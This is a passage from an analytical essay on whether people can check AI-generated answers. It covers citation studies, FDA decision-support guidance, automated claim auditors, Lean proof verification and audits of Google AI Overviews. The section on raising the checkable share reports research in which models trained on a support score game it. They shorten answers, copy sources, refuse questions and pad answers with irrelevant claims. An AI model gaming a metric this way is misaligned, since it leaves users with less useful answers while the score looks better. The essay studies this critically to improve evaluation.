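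Warren and colleagues found weaker effects. They showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer, so nobody could open its sources. People did not rate answers with source icons significantly higher for accuracy or trust than answers with no indicator, but they did trust them more than answers with a confidence percentage. Icons in a screenshot may be less persuasive than links in a working chatbot, but this result makes it doubtful that citations always raise trust.

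People can benefit from citations when they use them to check answers. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which sources made participants more confident. Participants who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the answer. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from the same line of research that people rely less on wrong answers that come with sources, whereas explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The benefit of citations depends on whether the linked sources support the claims, and they often do not.

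### Confidence labels, friendly chatbots and warnings

Warren and colleagues also tested labels that expressed high or low confidence, and attached both kinds to right and wrong answers. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams for a blood pressure drug instead of 100. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence labels 3.77 on average, and those with low-confidence labels 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the labels affected people's judgements as much as the answers' correctness did, even though the two were unrelated.

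In a real product, the label would help if the system were usually more confident when it was right and users knew what the label meant. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, a belief that would give a user little reason to check the answer herself.

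A chatbot's tone can also increase agreement without giving people anything to check. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a friendly version that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" It did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers emphasise this result because it was statistically significant. The increase for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so the friendly tone probably made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. This would do little damage if the chatbot were nearly always right, but it would not help anyone find its errors.

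General warnings help the least. Blanchard and colleagues found that warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three subjects. This may be because people cannot check everything, and a general warning makes every answer seem more likely to be wrong by the same vague amount. A description of where the system fails helps them choose which answers to check first.

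### Researchers skip checks too

Researchers know how to check a reference, and a false one in their paper can damage their reputation. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented citations, surveyed 94 researchers about their habits. About 42 per cent said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among those who reviewed other people's papers, about 77 per cent said they did not check the references thoroughly, and 80 per cent said they had never suspected a fake. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but people seldom claim to be more careless than they are.

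Looking up one title takes less than a minute, so lack of skill or access cannot be the main reason references go unchecked. The main reason may be that the person checking can expect little benefit. *GhostCite* also examined 56,381 published papers and found invalid or invented citations in about 1 per cent of them. A reviewer who looks up every reference in a paper will therefore usually find nothing wrong, and when she does find a fake, most of the benefit goes to the paper's future readers.

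## Who can check when the user cannot?

A reviewer who catches an invented reference protects readers who would never have looked it up. Someone else's check could protect the parent in the same way, even if she opens no link and phones nobody. The version of the claim under test allows for this, because it requires only that the answer can still be checked by the user, or by someone or something whose findings would reach her in time. That other checker could be a doctor, another user, a second AI system or a program that verifies proofs.

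### A doctor who can review the advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but Congress exempted some of it in the 21st Century Cures Act, on conditions that include review by the user. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must use medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, to offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing her judgement. It must also enable her to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

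The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains how developers can meet this last requirement. They should identify the intended users and patients and list the information the software needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and clinical studies for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. The same standard applies to complex or proprietary software.

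A doctor needs more than a large training set and a performance summary to check a tool's recommendation. In one FDA example, developers trained a tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The tool fails the FDA's test because the doctor cannot see which details it took from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on separate cases, or what led to the recommendation. Software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes if, among other things, it names the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's record matches them.

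This resembles Karnatak and colleagues' view that good performance cannot make up for a lack of access. But the law does not ban software that fails the test. It remains a device, and the FDA can require clearance or approval before anyone sells it. Where the doctor cannot examine the basis of the advice, a regulator may examine the software instead. Under the law, then, somebody should be able to check, but it need not be the person relying on the advice.

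Software for urgent decisions cannot be exempt from FDA device regulation, however clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations. The FDA does not accept that a doctor can independently review a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because she is unlikely to have time. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases when people must act quickly. The FDA therefore treats an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device. For less urgent decisions, the doctor only has to be able to review the basis for the recommendation, and nobody has to confirm that she does. People do not open most links, so in practice some exempt software may be used without review by either a doctor or a regulator.

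The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or caregivers. In an FDA example close to the parent's case, a program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient is a device, both because its user is not a professional and because the decision is urgent. The FDA may still not check such a program, because under separate policies it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software. The agency has promised to add examples to those policies as software for patients develops.

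The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an approach a developer might describe, and never mentions generative AI. It also classifies software by intended use, which leaves unclear how the FDA would treat a general chatbot that parents ask about doses even though its provider does not offer it for medical purposes. Even a chatbot built for doctors might have trouble qualifying, since its developer could hardly report test results for every kind of question a doctor might ask.

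### Other users who notice the error

No doctor stands between the parent and an ordinary chatbot, but she shares it with many other people. Suppose N people receive the same wrong answer, and each of them independently catches and reports the error with probability s. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − s)^N, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − s)^N.

Even if only one person in 1,000 would report the error (s = 0.001), a large audience is very likely to expose it.

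| People who receive the same wrong answer | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

This gives some support to the idea that an available check can justify reliance even by people who never use it. But the first report comes, on average, from the thousandth person, which is too late to help most of the 999 before her. Later users benefit only if the provider reads the report, judges it correctly and fixes the error, and the usual feedback button comes with no guarantee that the provider will do any of this.

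The formula also assumes that every user could notice the error. Only parents with the double-strength bottle have reason to question "4 millilitres". If one in 20 of the parents who ask has that bottle, the average chance of a report falls to 0.00005 per user, and the chance of at least one report from 10,000 users is only 39 per cent. If the dose is slightly too low and the fever goes down anyway, s may be close to zero, and even a very large audience is unlikely to produce a report.

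Chatbots weaken this protection further because they write each answer afresh. At s = 0.001, an encyclopedia page that shows one error to 10,000 readers would produce about ten reports, and so would a chatbot that makes 1,000 different errors, each in answers to 10 people. The encyclopedia's reports all concern the same error, and correcting it protects every later reader. The chatbot's reports concern about ten different errors, leaving about 990 unreported. Correcting only the reported answers would help almost no one, because nobody else may ever receive those exact answers.

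The loss is smaller if the errors have a common cause. A chatbot might word its dosing advice in 1,000 ways but assume the 30-milligram medicine every time. Someone at the provider who read the ten reports together could spot the pattern and have the chatbot ask about the medicine's strength. Users cannot easily spot it, because each sees only her own conversation. Two parents might notice a disagreement if they compared answers, but they would have to find each other first, while an encyclopedia's readers can discuss an error in public.

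### Programs that check each claim

Software can check an answer that only one person will ever see. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for legal questions in which one AI agent drafts an answer with citations and another audits it. The auditor sees the question, the retrieved passages and the finished draft, but not the drafter's reasoning, which could otherwise sway it. It splits the main body of the draft into single claims and marks each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

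Two legally trained annotators independently judged 148 of these claims without seeing the auditor's verdicts, and agreed with each other on 131. Among those 131, about 80 per cent of the claims the auditor flagged deserved a closer look (precision 0.802), and it flagged about 88 per cent of the claims that did (recall 0.875). These rates imply the following counts.

| | Annotators questioned the claim | Annotators accepted the claim |
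|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged it | 77 | 19 |
| Auditor passed it | 11 | 24 |

The bottom row is less reassuring than the headline figures. The annotators questioned 11 of the 35 claims that the auditor passed, or 31 per cent. A lawyer who checked only the flagged claims would miss these.

Recall may also be much lower in everyday use. Qian and colleagues sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the auditor's four verdicts, three of which are flags, so flagged claims made up three-quarters of the sample. If the auditor flagged 30 of every 100 claims in ordinary answers, then at the same rates about 24 of the flagged claims and 22 of the 70 passed claims would deserve a flag. Recall would then be about 52 per cent (24 of 46). This estimate is rough because the sample included only 35 passed claims.

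The annotators could not assess claims the auditor had failed to extract, which Qian and colleagues give as another reason to treat the published recall as an upper limit. The annotators were also collaborators on the project. The auditor's exact verdict matched theirs only 46 per cent of the time, so a flag is better treated as a reason to read the source than as a diagnosis of what is wrong.

The auditor and the drafter run on the same underlying model, so they may make the same errors, as even different companies' chatbots often do. The auditor also compares claims only with the passages the system retrieved. If one of these came from an overruled case, the auditor could approve a claim that accurately restated it.

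The audit also does not stop the system from releasing a bad answer. The system releases any draft that has the required structure and citation format, and the first draft had both in 98.6 per cent of 925 runs. In one example, the system answered that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The auditor marked the claim as unsupported, but the system released the answer with the claim still in it.

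Qian and colleagues also tried releasing an answer only after the audit had verified 95 per cent of its claims. The share of answers with both the right conclusion and citations that led to retrieved passages fell from 70.8 to 48.1 per cent, because repeated rewriting made the answers worse. Someone therefore still has to read the flags and decide what to do about them.

### Does assisted checking teach people to check?

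If people could learn from an automated checker, they might need it less over time. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Althea* with 961 American adults, who judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Althea, an AI fact-checking system, gave some of them a verdict with sources. Others used it to explore the evidence step by step, searched on their own, or read unrelated news. About ten days later, the researchers asked them to judge new claims without the system.

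| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Althea helped people a great deal while they had it. Ten days later, their accuracy on the claims they had already examined with it had fallen from about 85 to 58 per cent. On new claims, they did no better than people who had read unrelated news, but not detectably worse either. The experiment therefore gives no sign that one session damaged their ability to check claims, though it could not show what years of such help would do.

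The people who searched on their own seem to have kept their advantage, but this comparison is weaker. Churina and colleagues recruited them later and did not assign them at random with the others. Only 46 per cent came back for the second session, compared with 67 to 75 per cent in the other groups, and those who returned may have been unusually good at the task or unusually interested in it. They had also practised without Althea, so the second session was less of a change for them. They could use any tools they liked, and the researchers did not log their sources, so some may have asked a chatbot.

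The test was also favourable to Althea, since professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly all the claims and the system could look up their verdicts. On a separate benchmark, it scored 0.80 out of 1 for refuted claims and 0.68 for supported ones, but only 0.23 when the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. Automated checkers like this can bring professionals' work to far more people, but as the regress argument implies, somebody with independent access to the facts has to do that work first.

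### Proofs that a machine can verify

In mathematics, a program can provide a much stronger guarantee. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so a reader can accept the theorem without trusting the AI system that wrote the proof.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes checks on a set of Lean proofs. One check confirms that the files contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and add no axioms of their own. A program can do this, but a person must then confirm that the Lean statement matches the result named in the title, because a mistranslation can produce "a theorem that is true and off target" without any error message.

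For example, suppose a programmer wants to prove that her program sorts lists correctly, and states the theorem as "the output is always in ascending order". A program that deletes every entry satisfies this, because an empty list is never out of order. The proof would be valid even though she forgot to require that the output contain the same entries as the input. Similarly, Lean would accept a proof that 4 millilitres of a medicine at 30 milligrams per millilitre contain 120 milligrams, but it cannot confirm that this is the medicine in the parent's bottle.

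On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that Lean can check, but it is unclear whether the three withdrawn ones did. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign. The error could still have remained in a paper that came with a valid Lean proof, because the two need not contain the same argument.

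Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example of this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)²; at x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original proof would have been mistaken.

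Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. For another estimate, of pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean has confirmed the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate cannot cite the Lean code for it and has to check the written argument.

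A faithful translation must resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing, and they also prove that no computer program can do this for every text. A specialist can still read one theorem and its definitions carefully, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

A paper can also contain more results than its Lean code covers. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any shape with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also matches the standard sphere in its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a separate build report records that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist. Readers who rely on that broader result need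 to know that this check does not establish it.

### An answer that was hard to find but easy to check

Some answers outside pure mathematics are also much easier to check than to find. Several widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of securing digital communications, depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a backdoor. Human searchers had relied on an employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found, in under half an hour, that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

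Anyone with the program and the starting value can check Claude's answer by running the program and comparing the output with the published seeds. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he had reproduced the result. A chance match is practically impossible because each seed is 160 bits long. A search through a trillion wrong starting values would have less than one chance in 10³⁶ of producing a given seed.

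People who cannot program can reasonably rely on Valsorda's check, especially since other programmers can repeat it and would have good reason to report it if the check failed. The match shows where the seeds came from, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. It does not rule one out, because someone could have run the generator many times and kept the seeds that suited them.

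## Is the share of checkable answers a usable indicator?

Valsorda could check Claude's answer about the seeds thoroughly because it was a single answer. AI systems give too many answers for anyone to check each one as thoroughly, so an auditor who wants to know whether people can still check them has to count the checkable ones in a sample. This gives a checkable share, the proportion of answers or claims that meet a stated standard of checkability. It could fill a gap in the metrics of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues call for.

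### Seven standards for the same claim

An auditor can set the standard at several levels. The table shows seven of them, applied to the answer "4 millilitres" for the parent with the double-strength bottle.

| Standard | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|
| It has a citation | Yes, to a clinic's handout |
| The link opens | Yes |
| The source supports the claim | Yes, unless the auditor notices that the handout is about the 30-milligram version |
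| An independent source exists | Yes, the manufacturer's leaflet |
| The check is affordable | Yes, reading the label takes seconds |
| Someone makes the check | Probably not |
| An error gets corrected | Only if someone reports it and the provider acts |

The answer can pass the first five standards even if the child gets twice the proper dose. The standards generally become more demanding, but a claim can fail an early one and pass a later one. For example, an answer that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany without a citation fails a standard that requires one, though many independent sources confirm the answer.

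The standards also differ in how hard they are to measure. A program can test whether a link exists and opens, and a language model can check, with some errors, whether the page supports the claim. Someone has to trace where a source got its facts to find out whether it is independent, and the last three standards require studying what people and companies do. Most published figures therefore stop at the third standard. The choice among the first three already changes the share a great deal, since the links that Onweller and colleagues tested usually opened but often did not support the facts. The share would probably be far lower at the sixth standard, because people rarely click a source in an AI Overview.

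### Two audits of AI Overviews

Auditors can get very different results even when they apply the same standard. Two audits in 2026 checked Google's AI Overviews against the pages they cited. One found that the pages supported 89 per cent of claims, and the other found that they supported 47 per cent of statements.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. They used the language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to split these Overviews into single claims and compare each claim with every page the Overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0 per cent were unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0 per cent of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the pages conflicted with one another on 1.4 per cent.

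The true share of unsupported claims could be lower or higher. The software did not read social media posts or videos. If those had supported every missing or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share would have been about 5.3 per cent. Weather searches also inflated the share, because forecasts had changed by the time the software read the cited pages. But the share could also be too low, because people reviewed 40 of Grok's verdicts that a page supported a claim and found two too generous. If both claims were unsupported and the same error rate held throughout, the share would be about 15 per cent, though two errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

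Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in *Does the Citation Matter?* The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians have written grading criteria. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4 per cent of them. The researchers then used HallOumi, a classifier from the AI start-up Oumi, to check whether the pages cited for each statement supported it. Of the 12,175 statements it could score, HallOumi classified 5,735, or 47.1 per cent, as supported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

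| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, about half on sport | Health questions, 44 words long on average |
| Dates | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Unit | Single factual claims, without advice | Paragraphs and bullet points, including advice |
| Pages compared | Every page the Overview cited | Only pages cited for that statement |
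| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The subject alone cannot explain the gap. Health was the best-supported of the 19 topics in Xu and colleagues' audit, with support for 94.8 per cent of claims, although only 74 Overviews covered it. Question length cannot explain much either, since support rose only to 49.9 per cent when Agnoli and colleagues looked at shorter, single questions.

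The rules for counting probably matter more. Amani and colleagues found that when the nearest citation did not support a claim, other pages cited in the same answer often did. Xu and colleagues would count such a claim as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. The first audit would also have left out the instruction to keep the child awake, because Grok was told to skip advice. The units differ too. One audit scored paragraphs and passed those with support for at least half of their factual sentences, which could raise or lower the result. HallOumi was also stricter than human coders, and correcting for this narrows the gap from 42 points to 32. Google may have changed its system in the five months between the audits. Neither audit applied the other's rules to its own Overviews, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

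### Which statements belong in the denominator?

The health audit's figure of 47.1 per cent leaves out about half of the 24,060 statements in the Overviews. Of the statements left out, 4,271 were headings or conversational text, which need no source, and 4,996 were factual statements with no citation. For another 2,618, the software could not read at least one cited page and found no support in the pages it could read.

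| Denominator | Statements | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that HallOumi could score | 12,175 | 47.1% |
| All cited factual statements | 14,793 | 38.8% |
| Everything except headings and conversational text | 19,789 | 29.0% |
| All statements | 24,060 | 23.8% |

The numerator is 5,735 in every row. The first row measures the quality of citations that an auditor can read. For a user who picks a factual statement at random, 29.0 per cent is the better figure, because such statements often have no citation. That figure treats all 2,618 doubtful statements, whose cited pages could not be read, as unsupported. If those pages supported every one of them, it would be 42.2 per cent. The last row is the least useful because it also counts headings, which don't need a source.

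The first row also has a small bias in Google's favour, because a statement with an unreadable page was counted only if another page supported it. Such statements could raise the supported share but not lower it.

If an auditor publishes only the first figure, a company could improve it by removing citations from its weakest statements. This would shrink the denominator and leave users with even less to check.

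### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

HallOumi is itself an AI system that makes mistakes, so the share of statements it passes is not the share that really have support. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that it passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects. If the true supported share is *t*, then

observed share = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

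The first term counts the supported statements that HallOumi correctly passes, and the second counts the unsupported ones that it passes by mistake. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. To estimate the two error rates, Agnoli and colleagues had people judge 100 statements. HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 that people judged supported (76.1 per cent) and rejected 30 of the other 33 (90.9 per cent). The corrected share is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7 per cent. Across all 19,789 statements that were not headings or conversation, the correction raises the supported share from 29.0 to about 35 per cent, still counting doubtful statements as failures.

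The correction is based on only a hundred statements, so the uncertainty range is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 per cent. Only one person labelled each statement, so the audit does not show how often two people would have agreed. With fewer labels, the correction can fail completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which had only three labels of one kind for a set of films, three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. More labels narrow the range, but *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the correction still assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates in the sample as in everything else it scores.

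That assumption is especially risky when someone uses the indicator to follow a trend. Suppose Google's next model paraphrases its sources more freely, which lowers HallOumi's sensitivity from 76.1 to 70 per cent. Even if the true supported share stays at 56.7 per cent, HallOumi will pass only 43.6 per cent of statements. An auditor who keeps using the old error rates will estimate the share at 51.5 per cent and wrongly report a fall of about five points.

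*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such mistakes grow as the denominator of the correction shrinks. HallOumi's denominator is 0.67, so an error of one point in the observed share becomes 1.5 points after correction. On a set of biology questions, one judge's denominator was only 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one comparison of these two models on biology, using the error rates measured on one model's answers for both made the more accurate model look clearly worse. An auditor who compares a system before and after an update should therefore have people label a new sample each time.

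### Does a higher share mean better answers?

In the health audit, the share of an Overview's statements that had support was unrelated to its scores for accuracy and completeness, which GPT-4.1 assigned using the physicians' criteria. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures rank the Overviews identically. Overviews without citations received 40.4 per cent of the available points, compared with 39.2 per cent for those with citations.

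Errors in both measurements would have weakened any real relationship, though a strong one would probably still have been visible. Among the shorter questions, there was a slight relationship (0.06). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer largely from memory or look for citations after answering, in which case the citations would be weak evidence of the answer's quality.

A count of supported statements also cannot detect omissions, because missing content has no citation to score. When Overviews lost points for accuracy, 89 per cent of the loss came from missing content and 11 per cent from saying something wrong. An Overview that correctly cites a dose but never mentions that the medicine comes in two strengths can still have every statement supported.

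The checkable share therefore cannot substitute for measuring accuracy, but citations could still help people find errors if wrong statements lack support more often than right ones. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are wrong and the cited pages support 50. If none of the wrong statements has support, a reader who finds support can be sure the statement is right. If five of them do, a supported statement has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the same as a statement picked at random. The checkable share is 50 per cent in both cases. The health audit cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because it measured support for single statements but accuracy for whole Overviews.

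The share is an even worse measure of healthy reliance, because it describes answers and reliance depends on what people do with them. An Overview with perfect citations can still mislead someone who never opens them. People can also rely on a well-tested calculator without any citations.

### What an average hides

In the health audit, 9.4 per cent of Overviews had no citations, and the share rose with risk, from 6.4 per cent for low-risk questions to 8.1 per cent for medium-risk and 17.6 per cent for high-risk ones. Long questions account for much of this increase, since among shorter ones the share rose only from 4.3 per cent for low risk to 7.5 per cent for high risk. The share of scorable statements with support hardly differed by risk (45.0, 48.9 and 46.4 per cent), so an auditor who looked only at cited statements would have missed the increase in Overviews without citations.

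A missing citation is not always a serious defect, since someone with chest pain should call an ambulance before looking for a source. Agnoli and colleagues classed questions as high-risk partly because they described possible emergencies, and in those conversations 94.9 per cent of Overviews included advice to seek care with appropriate urgency.

Averages can also hide a small number of very bad answers. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 42 per cent of Overviews had support for every claim, but 205 (2.7 per cent) had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 of these had support for none.

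One remedy is to give high-stakes answers more weight. Suppose a system gives 900 low-stakes answers, of which 95 per cent are checkable, and 100 high-stakes answers, of which 50 per cent are. The overall share is 90.5 per cent. After an update, the low-stakes figure rises to 98 per cent and the high-stakes figure falls to 30 per cent. The overall share rises to 91.2 per cent, although the change is plainly for the worse. If each high-stakes answer counts ten times, the share falls from 71.3 to 62.2 per cent. If each counts twice, it falls by only about one point.

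Weighting therefore helps, but whoever chooses the weights largely decides how bad the result looks. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem. Someone still has to sort the questions, though, and their wording may not reveal the stakes. For example, two parents can type the same question about a dose when only one of them has the double-strength bottle.

### Asking the same question again

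Two people who ask the same question at the same moment may get different sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) ran each of 100 searches twice at the same time, with the same device type and location. Of the pages that appeared in either run, 66 per cent appeared in both for AI Overviews, 46 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for ordinary Google results. Small edits to the wording of a search, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also changed the sources of AI Overviews more than they changed ordinary results.

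The differences grow over time. In Xu and colleagues' audit, when the same search produced Overviews on different days, their sets of links were identical in only 0.24 per cent of cases. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeated searches on three other AI platforms every ten minutes and found that the cited sites still shifted. Few web pages would have changed between searches, so page changes are not the main reason for the shifts on those platforms.

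The average supported share can be much steadier than individual answers. In Xu and colleagues' audit, it was 89.0 per cent when every search counted and 89.1 per cent when repeated searches counted only once. An auditor can therefore estimate the average without knowing what any particular user will see.

The same average can also describe two very different situations. A share of 50 per cent could mean that half of all questions always get a checkable answer and the other half never do, or that every question gets one half the time. Asking again helps only in the second situation. If an auditor can collect 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 different questions once each gives the most precise average. Asking 125 questions eight times each gives a less precise average but shows which situation is closer to the truth.

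*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports a recommendation of seven to eight repetitions, but warns that it comes from a small set of Swiss searches. *Ask Again* (2026) adds that such recommendations concern whether a brand or source appears, not what one user sees in one answer.

An audit's results also depend on its sample and the settings it tests. In Goyal and colleagues' audit of Reddit's AI search, sources varied more for small communities than for large ones, so an audit of popular subjects would make the system look too stable. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), models changed their answers between runs more often with web search than without it. Auditors should therefore test the product people use, with its usual settings.

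### How to raise the share without helping anyone

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and its sources support six, for a share of 60 per cent. Adding ten easy, well-cited claims, such as that fever is common in children, raises the share to 80 per cent. Deleting the four unsupported claims raises it to 100 per cent, but if one of them was the only warning about bottle strength, the deletion leaves the parent worse off.

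Models learn these shortcuts when developers train them on the score. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. On one set of questions, the share rose from 87.1 to 98.9 per cent, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The model copied more of its text from the passages, and its answers contained fewer of the expected facts.

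A penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined 64.5 per cent of the questions and filled its answers with sentences that added nothing to the question. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept copying steady, but refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues did better by rewarding only supported sentences that the model wrote in its own words and that added something to the question. For someone who wants to check an answer, copying is less of a problem than missing content, since a quotation is the easiest thing to find on a page.

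Models can also pad their answers with correct but irrelevant claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model that was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues reproduced the method from that paper and found well-supported but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of its biographies. Among the tested methods that gave long answers, filtering out such claims lowered the share of correct claims by 4 to 15 percentage points.

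These experiments trained small models directly on a score, and companies may never do this with a public indicator. But a company that tests several versions of a product and releases the highest-scoring one will push in the same direction, even if nobody intends to cheat. Outsiders can also manufacture support for a claim. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship for journalists. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald, reports that Google repeated the claim a day later. The only source supporting it was Germain himself.

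Raising the share by withholding answers can also be a real improvement. Agnoli and colleagues want Google to stop showing Overviews for questions that are too complex or risky, which would probably raise the share. Whether this helped users would depend on what they found instead. Many would find ordinary search results, but the patient with ten days of pills left already had no one else to ask.

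### The best case for counting

The strongest argument for using the checkable share as an indicator is that it can fall while accuracy rises. Oumi tested AI Overviews on the same set of factual questions in October 2025 and February 2026, before and after Google upgraded the model behind them. According to the Miami Herald reprint, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40 per cent.

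Google objected that the questions do not resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. These flaws would affect the levels more than the change between rounds, because both rounds used the same questions. More seriously, Oumi compared the Overviews only with the passages that their links highlighted. If Google had started to highlight shorter passages, measured support would have fallen even if the full pages supported the answers as well as before. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one it used as a judge, so it has an interest in the result.

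The share of checkable answers also takes little computing power to measure. HallOumi judged the statements in the health audit within a week on a single consumer graphics card. Anyone can repeat such a test with the same questions, and a sudden fall in the share would be a good reason to look for a cause, such as publishers taking pages offline or a new model citing sources less reliably. The share can therefore serve as a warning sign, provided that the auditor states the standard and the denominator and corrects for the judge model's errors. It could not show whether independent sources were disappearing, whether people still checked answers, or whether anyone fixed the errors they found.

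### A proposed set of measures

The small set of measures proposed below could cover more of the seven standards. Its sample sizes and thresholds are judgements that a pilot study would have to test.

| Measure | What it detects | How to sample it | What counts as deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | Citations that are missing or do not support the claim | Every quarter, ask 1,000 questions from real use, half of them high-stakes, and judge one random factual claim from each answer; uncited claims count as failures | A fall beyond the margin of error in either group, two quarters in a row |
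| Useful answers | Errors, omissions, padding and needless refusals | Have experts grade 300 of the same answers for accuracy, completeness and relevance | A lower score, or more refusals of questions that experts consider safe to answer |
| Errors found | Sources that are missing, too costly or not independent | Every year, give people ten minutes to check 200 wrong answers mixed with 200 right ones, using any source they like | People find fewer errors, need more time or reject more right answers |
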